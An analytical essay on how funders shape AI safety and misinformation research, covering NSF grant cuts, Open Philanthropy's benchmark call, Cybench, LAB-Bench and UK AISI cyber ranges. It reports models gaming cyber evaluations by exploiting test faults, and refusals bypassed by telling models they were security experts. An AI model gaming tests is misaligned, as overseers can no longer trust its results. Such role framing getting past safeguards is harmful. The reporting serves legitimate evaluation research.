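The immediate loss of research was smaller than the value of the cancelled grants suggests, because many projects were well advanced. Bainbridge describes one award to a young researcher that NSF ended after paying about 80% of the money, and three linked grants, almost due to finish, for collecting data on disinformation. Gawronski's project had already produced at least seven publications.

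The unspent part of a grant may pay for the last round of a survey, or for a doctoral student who has two years left. Indicator expected students and junior researchers to lose some or all of their income, and dozens of studies to end unfinished.

Counts of cancelled grants also leave out the projects that never started. NSF sent back proposals that didn't match its new priorities, including some that outside experts had already reviewed. FABBS's *NSF Terminates Grants and Dismantles Advisory Committees* (2025) reports that proposals awaiting only a final signature went back to programme staff for another review. Nobody has published a count of the misinformation proposals that were sent back, or of the researchers who decided not to apply.

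Some researchers will probably change their vocabulary instead of their subject. A team could keep its methods and describe them as work on AI or online fraud, for example. NSF gave teams an obvious incentive to do this when it announced $100 million for five AI research institutes in July 2025, but there is no good measure of how many have responded. Bainbridge suggests that political hostility might fade if researchers studied online cultural differences in general and classified messages by perspective instead of truth. That would change the research itself, because a dataset labelled by perspective can't show whether people believe something false about a vaccine.

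There is little sign that other funders have filled the gap. The University of California researchers told the court that they had no alternative funding readily available, though most of them worked on other subjects. The Digital Safety Research Institute has continued some of DARPA's work on synthetic media. Germany announced new disinformation projects in March 2026, but American teams can't ordinarily apply for German grants. An anonymous researcher quoted in Indicator said that technology companies could use their own money to address faked images and videos but had not done so.

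Publication counts will be slow to reflect the grant cancellations. Papers often appear a year or more after the work is done, and NSF supported only a small share of the world's misinformation research. The number of papers published in 2026 could be almost as high as before, even if most of the teams that lost grants had already broken up.

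## AI safety calls and the benchmarks they paid for

By the time governments revised their AI safety categories in 2025, the British and American safety institutes were testing new models with benchmarks paid for by Open Philanthropy, a private funder now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy had published a call for such benchmarks in November 2023.

### The 2023 call

In its call, Open Philanthropy asked for better tests of agents built on language models, which it hoped would narrow a disagreement among experts. Some expected agents to outperform professionals at virtually every task within five to twenty years, while others thought that narrow benchmarks and anecdotes had exaggerated what the models could do. Most benchmarks at the time consisted of self-contained questions, so neither side could tell from a high score how an agent would do in a real job.

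Open Philanthropy wanted to know when agents would be able to replace people in large professions, cause large-scale destruction, or greatly speed up research. Its examples of destruction included stealing billions of dollars and developing biological weapons. It treated all three abilities as signs of how much agents might soon affect the world, although speeding up research and doing someone's job well are not harms in the ordinary sense. As a result, a test of data science and a test of hacking could both win money under the heading "potential risks from advanced AI".

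Open Philanthropy gave priority to benchmarks that resembled real work, included some tasks with serious consequences, and let scores rise gradually as models improved. To get them, it would accept tasks that cost thousands of dollars to run or needed a human grader, and benchmarks with only ten or twenty tasks. DARPA's speech contests, by contrast, had relied on cheap, automatic scores for narrow tasks.

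The benchmark call excluded tests of a model's values, its fairness or whether it refuses harmful requests. It also excluded surveys, forecasts and randomised trials of what language models do in practice. Open Philanthropy invited those in a sister call, which closed after $2 million in grants, according to Coefficient Giving. The benchmark call closed in July 2024 after $25 million in grants. The funder therefore spent about twelve times as much on testing agents as on other ways of estimating language models' effects, although benchmarks may cost more to build or may have attracted better proposals.

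Records of seven grants from the call appear on Open Philanthropy's pages, in Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development* and *Center for Open Science — LLM Research Benchmark*, and in two Longterm Wiki copies, *Princeton University — AI R&D Benchmark* and *Cambridge in America — Data Science Benchmark*.

| Recipient | Grant | What the benchmark tests | Record |
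|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | $2,946,250 | Biology research | Good Ventures |
| Stanford University | $2,937,000 | Cybersecurity | Open Philanthropy |
| New York University | $2,077,350 | Cyber operations | Open Philanthropy |
| University of Maryland | $1,721,079 | Cybersecurity | Open Philanthropy |
| Center for Open Science | $1,700,000 | Evaluating, replicating and conducting research | Good Ventures |
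| Princeton University | $863,143 | AI research and development | Longterm Wiki |
| Cambridge in America | $517,693 | Data science | Longterm Wiki |

These grants total about $12.8 million, half of what the call paid out. The three for cybersecurity total $6.7 million, so cybersecurity received at least a quarter of all the money.

Some of the recipients had commented on a draft of the call. Open Philanthropy thanks 13 outside experts for their comments, including Percy Liang, who later led the Stanford cybersecurity project, and Tatsunori Hashimoto, also of Stanford. Hashimoto later received $880,000 to study how well agents come up with research ideas, though Open Philanthropy's record doesn't identify the grant as part of the call. In a small field, the people best able to criticise a call are often the most likely to apply. Researchers may therefore have supplied some of the definition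 that the funder then paid them to work with.

Open Philanthropy had also considered whether the benchmarks would do harm by helping developers build powerful AI sooner, but decided that the benefits outweighed this risk. One critic was not persuaded and pointed out that at least two of the grants went to professors who were developing agents themselves.

### Two-thirds of the money, or something like it

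In late 2024 an outside analyst spent a few hours going through Open Philanthropy's grants database, which listed about $28 million in technical AI safety grants for the year. The analyst classified 68% of that money as funding for evaluations and benchmarking. Excluding that category, technical safety grants had fallen by about 80% since 2022. The analyst worried that the funding would produce an excellent understanding of when dangerous systems appear but wouldn't prevent anyone from building them.

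The analyst classified grants roughly, usually by title alone, and warned readers to expect errors. Titles can mislead, as with Hashimoto's grant, which Open Philanthropy filed as a benchmark but whose description is about a large experiment on research ideas.

In reply, one of the funder's grantmakers agreed with most of the analysis and confirmed that many of the year's grants had come from the benchmark call. But the list was incomplete, because two months of the year remained and some approved grants weren't yet on the website. The grantmaker therefore called $28 million a modest underestimate, which shouldn't be compared directly with earlier years' totals.

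The gap was fairly large. Coefficient Giving later put its technical safety grants for 2024 at $46 million. If the two figures cover the same kinds of grant, the database was missing $18 million. Evaluations would then have received between 41% of the full total, if none of the missing money went to them, and 80%, if all of it did. They were therefore a large part of the year's spending, but the 68% figure is not reliable enough to show that they were most of it.

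The grantmaker also disputed the idea that evaluations don't lead to action. If a test shows what a model can do and how fast that is changing, people may be more willing to add safeguards that take time and money. Whether this happens depends on who uses the tests, and we can trace that for two of the benchmarks.

### Cybench

The Stanford grant went to *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024), which took its 40 tasks from four "capture the flag" competitions dating from 2022 to 2024. In these competitions, teams find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a secret piece of text, the flag. Nearly half of the tasks came out after December 2023, so most of the models first tested could not have seen the solutions to those tasks during training.

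Because the tasks came from real competitions, the researchers could also measure difficulty objectively by how long the first human team took to solve each one. The times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. An ordinary professional would probably need longer, since these are the fastest teams' times.

For each task, the agent gets a description and some files, and works on a virtual computer with common hacking tools. It scores 1 if it finds the flag and 0 if it doesn't. Because early models failed at most of the tasks, the team also divided the tasks into smaller questions. For a login page protected by one-time passwords, the agent first had to name the file that contained the account details, and for the fifth and last question it had to give the flag. In one run GPT-4o answered four of the five correctly, for a subtask score of 80%.

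The researchers tested eight models. These were the four that solved the most tasks without help:

| Model | Tasks solved without help | Average subtask score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 of 40 (17.5%) | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 of 40 (10%) | 36.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 4 of 40 (10%) | 46.8% |

The choice of score changes the ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the most tasks, but o1-preview answered the largest share of the smaller questions. Without help, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes.

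Some models had refused to take part in early trials, so the team told them they were cybersecurity experts assessing a system for vulnerabilities. Refusals then became rare. This matches Open Philanthropy's request for a measure of how competent agents are when they don't refuse.

Cybench matches the call in other ways too. Its subtasks give partial credit, which Open Philanthropy had suggested so that scores would rise gradually, and its hardest tasks take people many hours. But Zhang and colleagues also had other reasons for building it. They cite the 2023 US executive order on AI, which urged more work on benchmarks for cyber risk, and earlier capture-the-flag tests by UK AISI and OpenAI that outsiders could not run. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* dates the award to July 2024, a month before the paper appeared, so the team had probably done much of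 the work by then, though the promise of money may have come earlier. These records show that Open Philanthropy helped pay for Cybench and got roughly what it had asked for, but not that Cybench wouldn't have existed otherwise.

The records also use different terms for the subject. Good Ventures gives the purpose as measuring "cyberoffense", while Open Philanthropy uses "cybersecurity" in its description. Both terms fit because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, an agent that finds weaknesses can help a company fix them or help a criminal exploit them.

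Cybench is now too easy for the best models. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports scores of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 100% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic used only 35 of the 40 tasks, for technical reasons, and its set-up differed from Stanford's, so the comparison with Stanford's 17.5% is inexact. Still, the best score rose from 17.5% to 100% in about 20 months, and Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative enough about its strongest models.

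### Useful biology, dangerous biology

FutureHouse, which received the largest of the seven grants, is a nonprofit that wants to build semi-autonomous AI scientists. Its benchmark, LAB-Bench, came out in 2024. The public version has 1,967 multiple-choice questions in eight categories, covering skills such as reading a table in a paper, searching a database, working with DNA sequences and planning a cloning experiment. Each question on laboratory protocols presents a procedure containing a deliberate mistake, and the model has to work out how to correct it.

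FutureHouse built LAB-Bench to measure useful skills, with a grant for testing how well language models "perform biology R&D". *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a successor from some of the same people, describes the original as the first benchmark of practical biological research for AI systems. The team hopes the new benchmark will help people develop better AI tools for science, so on this reading a rising score is good news. The paper points to skills with low scores, such as using specialised databases, as priorities for developers.

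Government testers treated the same scores as a possible sign of danger. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024. US AISI, the American institute, used part of LAB-Bench to study how someone might misuse the model's biological abilities. This was a sensible choice because models were already close to experts on textbook questions, so testers would have learned little about risk from another good score on those. LAB-Bench tested practical skills and included scores from PhD-level biologists for comparison.

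Without extra tools, Claude scored well below the experts in every category tested except reading tables. With tools, it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

Some of the interest in LAB-Bench as a measure of danger was there from the start. Open Philanthropy had mentioned both biological weapons and faster research in its call, and it paid for the benchmark from its AI risk budget. By 2025 it was presenting LAB-Bench to other donors as a benchmark for "biological risk". The builders were interested in usefulness, the testers wanted to learn about misuse, and the funder had both in mind.

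The two readings support different conclusions. Suppose a model gets 30% of the protocol questions right and an expert 80%. The model would be a poor assistant in a vaccine laboratory, and probably a poor one for someone trying to grow a dangerous virus, so the low score is reassuring in one respect. If the model reaches 90%, the vaccine laboratory has good reason to try it, but we still don't know whether it could help a novice with the hardest steps of making a weapon, because the questions don't cover those. Open Philanthropy made the same point about both benchmarks in its 2025 call. It said that Cybench measured a precursor of catastrophic ability and didn't directly test whether a model could find the most valuable unknown flaws in software.

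Models' progress has been less even on LAB-Bench than on Cybench. Laurent and colleagues report that models now score near the maximum or outperform people in several categories, including cloning, although the researchers warn that the human comparison there has limitations. Database questions remain hard. Its successor, LABBench2, has more than 1,900 tasks and replaces most of the multiple-choice questions with open ones. In a cloning task, for instance, the model must now design the whole procedure, and a program checks whether it would work. The models Laurent and colleagues compared scored 26% to 46% lower on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench.

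Much of that extra difficulty comes from having to find the right paper or database entry. This makes LABBench2 a better test of a research assistant, but not necessarily a better test of danger, since a malicious user who already has the paper can give it to the model.

Some researchers have therefore designed new benchmarks around the harm itself. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) is a set of computer-based biology tasks for agents, built specifically for biosecurity. People who want better biology tools and people worried about misuse now have separate tests, where LAB-Bench had served both.

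### Why the institutes borrowed tests

US AISI also ran Cybench on the new Claude, while UK AISI used its own cyber tasks and kept its biology findings private. The institutes had only a limited period of access before release, which made a free, public benchmark with human scores very convenient, whatever its original purpose. Their second report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) shows that they used LAB-Bench again a month later, on OpenAI's o1.

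Companies adopted the benchmarks too. Anthropic reported Cybench scores for its models, and OpenAI wrote its own version of the LAB-Bench protocol questions, with open-ended answers instead of multiple choice.

It is less clear how much the scores influenced decisions. The institutes shared their early findings with Anthropic before the release, but warned that nobody should take the results as a sign that the model was or wasn't safe to release. The tests covered few subjects, and users would later find ways to get more out of the model. This only weakly supports the grantmaker's argument that evaluations lead to safeguards, because it shows that the right people looked at the scores but not that they did anything differently.

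### From puzzles to whole networks

By mid-2026, testers needed harder benchmarks. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that several companies were building new ones for offensive cyber tasks, including Irregular, a testing company that works closely with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the research group Epoch AI, Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting software flaws, but both were so close to the maximum on several older benchmarks that their scores could hide the difference. Newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym revealed it.

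Irregular's newer test, FrontierCyber, uses real software and hardware in place of puzzles. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on it:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The newer model is clearly stronger. The difficulty labels are less convincing, because the older model did slightly better on "hard" challenges than on "easy" ones, and the newer one did better on "hard" than on "medium". Cybench could rank its tasks by how long human teams had taken to solve them. Such records may not exist for untried attacks on real systems.

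UK AISI has moved towards cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an agent must attack from start to finish. This requires the agent to combine many skills, whereas a capture-the-flag task usually tests one. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes the first two ranges, a 32-step attack on a company network called "The Last Ones" and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Models got further when testers gave them more computing power, and the researchers found no point at which this stopped helping, so a model's score depends partly on the tester's budget.

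In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones". According to UK AISI, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model averaged 16.

The institute then built harder ranges with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no way in left on purpose. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) counts 12 runs for that model.

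The test favoured the attacker in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, a set-up mistake gave the models extra access at the start, and OpenAI's safeguards were off. The result doesn't show what a member of the public could do with the released model. But it is much closer to evidence of dangerous ability than a Cybench score is, because the models found routes the testers had not planted.

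The result also gives the grantmaker's argument better support than the 2024 tests did. UK AISI said it supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk, and within days it led the National Cyber Security Centre to tell organisations to reassess their defences now. However, a government had built this test for itself, and the philanthropic benchmarks were by then out of date.

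It is uncertain how long the new tests will remain useful. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates how quickly the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete is growing. In November 2025, the institute estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut its estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on were ahead of even that faster trend. If the length doubles every 4.7 months, tasks ten times longer than today's models can complete would be within reach in about 16 months.

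Cheating is another difficulty with harder tests. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. If a model gets the flag by exploiting a fault in the test instead of the system it was supposed to attack, an automatic scorer could record a success. People then have to read through what the agent did, which removes some of the convenience that made benchmarks attractive.

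### What a list of refusals makes visible

Open Philanthropy's call left out whether models refuse to help, but other organisations started with that question. MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and universities, publishes AILuminate, a benchmark that sends chatbots prompts in 12 categories of hazard and grades them on how often they give an unacceptable reply. Only one category covers weapons that could kill large numbers of people. The others include violent crime, child sexual exploitation, self-harm, hate, defamation and invasion of privacy.

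The difference is easiest to see with two invented models.

| | Hacking tasks it can solve | Harmful requests it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 36 of 40 | 10 of 1,000 |
| Model B | 4 of 40 | 400 of 1,000 |

A capability benchmark would rank model A as less safe than model B, because anyone who stole model A or found a way around its safeguards would have a capable hacker. A benchmark like AILuminate would reverse that ranking, because model B might give a suicidal teenager dangerous advice, even though it couldn't break into much.

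US AISI reported the new Claude's results on LAB-Bench and Cybench, and also used HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, to test how well the model's safeguards held up against known attacks. Open Philanthropy had named HarmBench in its call as an example of what it would not fund. The benchmarks from that call alone would have shown how capable Claude was, but not how hard it was to misuse.

UK AISI also studies some harms on neither list. Since September 2025 it has published work on whether chatbots misinform voters, and on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear. The 2023 call would have excluded the voter research as a study of real-world effects and the sycophancy research as a test of a model's values.

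I don't think the call's exclusions were a mistake. Developers already had commercial reasons to test whether their chatbots insult people or give dangerous advice, and fewer reasons to find out how well their models could attack a network. A funder that wants to add something should look for neglected tests. The exclusions become a problem if many funders share them, or if readers treat the resulting benchmarks as a complete measure of AI safety.

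### How concentrated the money is

In an October 2025 appeal for more donors, Coefficient Giving said that it and Good Ventures made up "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding", and that others could "correct our blind spots". As an example, it said it had been slow to act on its view that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive, and was glad that a smaller fund had supported some of that work in the meantime.

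Large funders rarely admit this, although the admission was also useful for recruiting donors. The funder didn't give its share as a percentage, but it estimated that philanthropists had spent about 20 times as much on climate change in 2023 ($9 billion to $15 billion) as on AI safety in 2024. That implies roughly $450 million to $750 million for AI safety.

Concentrated funding affects grantees as well as topics. Coefficient Giving says many of its leading grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single source, such as Good Ventures. For those groups, a dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give roughly one more, so a new donor's choices could direct about twice the money donated. Good Ventures also turns down some grants that Coefficient Giving considers outstanding, and it may not be a good fit for some groups, such as certain conservative policy organizations.

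New donors don't necessarily bring new ideas, however. Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 individuals who give significant amounts to AI safety, and offers to build lists of grants for others. If these donors follow its advice, their money will increase total funding but do little for the areas that existing funders overlook. Coefficient Giving tries to fit each list to the donor's interests, though, and refers donors to independent advisers such as Longview Philanthropy.

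One critic, who had run an AI policy group, checked the public profiles of grantmakers at five of the main AI safety funders and found that almost none had worked in philanthropy outside effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited money. This shared background is a reason not to treat the five funders' views about which harms matter as independent. It doesn't prove that the grantmakers will make the same choices, though, and the critic was mainly objecting to grants for policy work.

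Funding has changed since then, though there is no complete total for 2026. Coefficient Giving's technical grants more than tripled in 2025, partly through its broad call for technical safety research. Evaluations may therefore be a smaller part of its portfolio than in 2024, but nobody seems to have repeated the analysis. The first Alignment Project grants, announced by AISI in February 2026, come to roughly a quarter of what Coefficient Giving gave to technical safety in 2025. These grants pay for research on making AI systems behave as intended, not for measuring what the systems can do. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend much more, but only part of it on safety.

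These additions probably make AI safety less dependent on one philanthropic funder. Governments and companies also now build many of the leading tests of dangerous capabilities themselves, which may be the more important change for those tests. Stanford published all of Cybench's tasks and code, so anyone with enough computing power could check a company's score. Zhang and colleagues released it in 2024 partly because outsiders couldn't run the tests that UK AISI and OpenAI were using. A range that an institute designs and runs is harder for outsiders to repeat, and Irregular works closely with the developers whose models it tests.

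## How much of the pattern is the funders' doing

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures published records of their benchmark grants, so anyone can trace Cybench back to a call for proposals. Most papers are harder to trace to a funder. Often the only public record of the funding is the acknowledgement, a sentence or two in which the researchers name their funders. Specialists in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, collect thousands of these statements and compare them with the papers' topics.

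### From a thank-you note to a database

*Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), a study of how scientists adopt AI models, names Microsoft, "Open Philanthropy/Good Ventures" and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation as funders, but gives a grant number only for Sloan. It also acknowledges research credits from OpenAI and the use of a supercomputing centre's machines. To use this, an analyst has to pick out the funders, match each name to an organisation, and decide what the paper is about.

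Databases such as Web of Science pick out funders' names automatically. Grassano, Rotolo and colleagues (2016), in *Funding Data from Publication Acknowledgements*, checked the results by reading 7,510 UK cancer papers from 2011, of which 52.1% named a funder. Web of Science found about 93% of those papers but got the list of funders wrong in about 32% of cases. PubMed found fewer than half of the papers that named a funder. In one paper, a company that had paid for the research appeared only in the disclosure statement, not in the acknowledgements. *Funding Covid-19 research* (2022) describes two papers whose funding sections reported no funding, although the acknowledgements mentioned an organisation that had given financial support.

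Errors that change over time are more misleading, because they look like trends. According to *Characterization, description, and considerations for the use of funding acknowledgement data* (2016), Web of Science has too few acknowledgements from before 2009 to be reliable, and began adding them for its social science index only in 2015. Many misinformation studies are social science, so a chart of funded misinformation papers could jump just before the 2016 US election simply because the database changed. Coverage also improved after 2009. In hand checks, *Cooperation and interdependence in global science funding* (2023) found that the database had missed a funder for 24 of 150 papers from 2009, compared with 8 of 150 from 2018.

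Matching funder names is partly guesswork. The German Research Foundation and the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft are the same organisation, and a search for "Coefficient Giving" will miss every paper that lists the funder under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) started with 78,333 funder names. One person checked the 4,206 names that appeared at least ten times, which made up 5% of the names but 74% of all mentions. A program then searched the rest for names that closely resembled those of known companies. This kind of matching could confuse an Amazon rainforest research fund with the retailer.

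The choice of topic can matter more than either of these steps. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences from their titles and abstracts, counting papers as safety research if they were about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, had used a broader definition that included robustness and explainability. Both studies covered 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller labelled as safety, but only 27% of these met Silva's definition. A funder of all these papers could claim 1,882 safety papers under the broader definition but only about 514 under Silva's.

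Some collections also define a topic by who works on it. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) extended a set of AI safety papers with work from a list of 35 labs and other chosen authors. This is a sensible way to find papers that a keyword search would miss. But if a funder had helped set up many of the listed labs, an estimate of its share of safety research based on this collection would be high partly because of how the list was drawn up.

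### Support that nobody records

Even a perfect database of acknowledgements would leave out much of the support researchers receive, most of all their salaries. Grassano and colleagues wrote to authors whose papers had no acknowledgement section, excluding case reports, and 49 replied. Of these, 61% said their employer had contributed, and 18% had received outside money that they hadn't mentioned. Researchers don't think of their wages as a grant, but they rarely leave out their outside funding completely. The team estimated that fewer than 3% of all the papers had outside funding but named no funder.

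Gnewuch and Ruas identify funding mainly from acknowledgements, which leaves a serious gap in AI, where some of the largest funders are also employers. A team at Google that writes a paper on company time may have no grant to acknowledge. Gnewuch and Ruas's 19,820 "non-funded" papers may therefore include work that a technology company paid for in full.

Computing credits are also easy to miss when counting research funding. Grassano and colleagues counted support only when it was clearly financial, so they would probably not count OpenAI as a funder for providing research credits. Yet a team that can't afford to run a large model may depend more on the credits than on a small cash grant. Gnewuch and Ruas say their study could not capture some kinds of company support, including access to models, data and expertise.

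Influence through access to data is the hardest to trace. A platform that decides who may see its data or run an experiment can favour one question over another without paying anyone. Other ties to companies often go unmentioned too. In the sample of Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 227 papers declared no competing interests, but 42% of them had a tie to a technology company that was recent enough to disclose.

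### What the AI studies can show

Silva counted 34 safety papers at the ten conferences in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, a rise from 0.5% to 6.4% of all papers. Interpretability, red-teaming, and training models to behave as intended together made up 72% of the total. Only 11 papers in six years were mainly about testing for dangerous capabilities. But Silva left out the conferences' separate dataset and benchmark tracks, where researchers often publish such tests.

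Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and identified 1,178 as safety and reliability research. A language model then put each of these into one of eight categories:

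- testing and evaluation
- alignment before release
- risks after release, including persuasive or addictive behaviour
- ethics and bias
- safety of AI agents
- interpretability and transparency
- policy and governance
- privacy and security

Company research was concentrated in alignment and in testing and evaluation, and the concentration grew over time. Risks after release received little attention. Assigning each paper to only one category exaggerates this somewhat, because some papers on sycophancy were counted under alignment. Strauss and colleagues therefore searched all the generative AI papers for words connected with high-risk uses and behaviour, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These words appeared in about 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. After they divided credit for joint papers, misinformation accounted for 8 of the companies' 1,527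 papers and 53 of the universities' 3,578, even though the search terms included "spam" and "phishing".

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviewed 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Better use of human feedback accounted for 39% of them and interpretability for 24%. None was mainly about the safety of several AI systems interacting, or about controlling a model that its developer doesn't trust. The review covers only technical work on large-scale accidents and misuse, so it can't show whether the companies neglected everyday misinformation. It also leaves out unpublished research, which companies may keep private to protect a commercial advantage or to avoid helping attackers.

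These two studies sort papers by their authors' employers, so a Stanford professor with a Google grant counts as a university researcher, and a company's spending shows up only through papers by its own staff.

*The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) does link topics to grants. It compares research on robot rights and the moral status of machines with research on reducing bias in AI:

| Topic | Papers | Linked grants | Grants per 100 papers |
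|---|---|---|---|
| Robot rights and moral status | 9,694 | 1,591 | 16 |
| Reducing bias | 8,769 | 4,467 | 51 |

Bias research had about three times as many grants per paper as robot rights research, but fewer papers. Money was not necessary for a large literature on robot rights, perhaps because a philosopher can write a paper without a laboratory or a dataset. The comparison doesn't show what would happen to either subject if funders swapped their priorities.

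Gnewuch and Ruas studied 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, the median paper with company funding had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 10 for papers that named no funder. Companies may get more citations because they choose stronger teams or because their papers introduce widely used and cited software. Citations measure how much attention a paper received, not why its authors chose the subject.

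| Study | How it connects papers to money | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Silva | It doesn't | Topics over time |
| Strauss and colleagues | Authors' employers | Topics at companies and universities |
| Delaney and colleagues | Authors' employers | Topics at three companies |
| *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* | Grants linked to papers | Grants per paper on two topics |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | Acknowledgements | Citations by type of funder |
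| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | Grants, jobs and joint papers | Whether company ties are more common in some topics |

All six studies describe a pattern, and the last three show how it corresponds to funding. None measures how far a funder changed what researchers worked on. Myers measured that for biomedicine, and Popp and colleagues did for energy, but nobody seems to have done so for AI safety.

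### Other explanations for the same pattern

Researchers may study a harm simply because it is serious. This is difficult to test without an agreed measure of severity, and there may never be one for catastrophes that haven't happened. We can at least compare what safety researchers publish with what they say they fear most. Silva found 28 papers, or 1.3% of the safety total, on dangerous capabilities, biological risk, scheming and the control of untrusted models. That looks like a poor match, but interpretability researchers may also hope to prevent a catastrophe. Funders and researchers can also respond separately to how serious a harm is, in which case their choices would agree even if neither influenced the other.

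Sudden events have a similar effect but are easier to date. Misinformation research changed after the 2016 US election and again during COVID-19, but funders were reacting to the same news as everyone else, so we can't tell from the timing alone who led. For AI safety, the obvious event is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Silva's count rose from 160 safety papers in 2023 to 580 in 2024. Open Philanthropy published its benchmark call in November 2023, just before this increase, but the timing is weak evidence that the call caused it. Open Philanthropy's grant for Cybench dates from July 2024, by which time researchers had probably written most of that year's conference papers. The call also mostly didn't fund the kinds of research that grew with the new chatbots, such as red-teaming.

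The supply of data explains some choices well, such as the Berkeley team's decision to make its own miscaptioned images for Twitter-COMMs. It may also explain why universities publish little about AI systems in use, since companies hold the records of users' conversations with chatbots. It doesn't explain why the companies publish even less. A shortage of data could account for the universities' part of the gap that Strauss and colleagues found, and reluctance to publicise faults in their own products could account for the companies' part.

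Ease of scoring is a better-supported explanation. Among Silva's safety papers, 94% used automated metrics and about 1% studied people, compared with 69% and about 10% of papers on AI ethics. Part of the difference comes from where the papers appeared, because specialist ethics conferences welcome interviews and surveys more than machine learning conferences do. Still, Open Philanthropy had been willing to pay for slower and more expensive tests. If money were the only obstacle, such offers should eventually make those methods common. That hadn't happened by 2025, although one funder's offer has limited influence on a whole field's habits.

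Companies have their own reasons to prefer some safety research. Delaney and colleagues considered whether each kind would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Human feedback, the most common subject, makes chatbots less offensive and more helpful, so a company would want it even if nobody worried about catastrophe. They predicted little company work on interactions between AI systems, small demonstrations of misaligned behaviour, or systems that are safe by design. The counts fit these predictions, but the team had already seen them when it assessed the incentives. Checking the predictions against papers published since July 2024 would be a fairer test.

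Strauss and colleagues also blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk, but they don't test either explanation. The difference between 4% and 6% is too small to give their argument much support. If companies' interests were the main reason for the neglect of high-risk uses, universities should have done far more work on them. But some academics depend on company money or hope to work for a company later, which would narrow the difference.

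When companies support outside academics, they may be choosing people who already work on certain topics more than changing what those people study. In Bak-Coleman and colleagues' data, a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. Comparing each person's topics before and after their first grant would help to distinguish the two effects.

A call can also reflect existing research when the funder takes advice from people who later apply, as Open Philanthropy did with Percy Liang. If the terms of a call appear in the advisers' earlier papers, those advisers probably supplied the definition. The funder may still have changed how much work they did and who else joined them. An analyst would need drafts of the call, which funders rarely publish, to see which suggestions the funder accepted.

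Topics can now also converge through applicants' use of large language models. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) links the use of these models in NSF and NIH proposals with ideas more similar to recently funded work, and suggests that the change extends beyond wording. If so, past grants could influence new proposals through a chatbot's suggestions, even without a new call from the agency.

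### A worked estimate

Comparing harms the way Popp and colleagues compared scientists is one way to address several of these explanations at once. The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in research on a funded harm with the change in research on a similar harm that received no special funding.

Suppose a health agency publishes a call for research on false claims about vaccines. We count the papers on this topic in a group of journals that publish 10,000 articles a year, and compare them with papers on false claims about diets. All the numbers are invented.

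| Subject | Share of papers before the call | Share after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine claims (funded) | 2.0% | 3.5% | +1.5 points |
| Diet claims (comparison) | 1.0% | 1.4% | +0.4 points |

estimated effect = (3.5 − 2.0) − (1.4 − 1.0) = 1.1 percentage points

That is 110 extra papers a year. This estimate uses the growth in diet papers to account for everything that would have increased papers on both subjects anyway, such as better software or greater public interest in false health claims. It depends on the assumption that the share of vaccine papers would also have grown by 0.4 points without the call.

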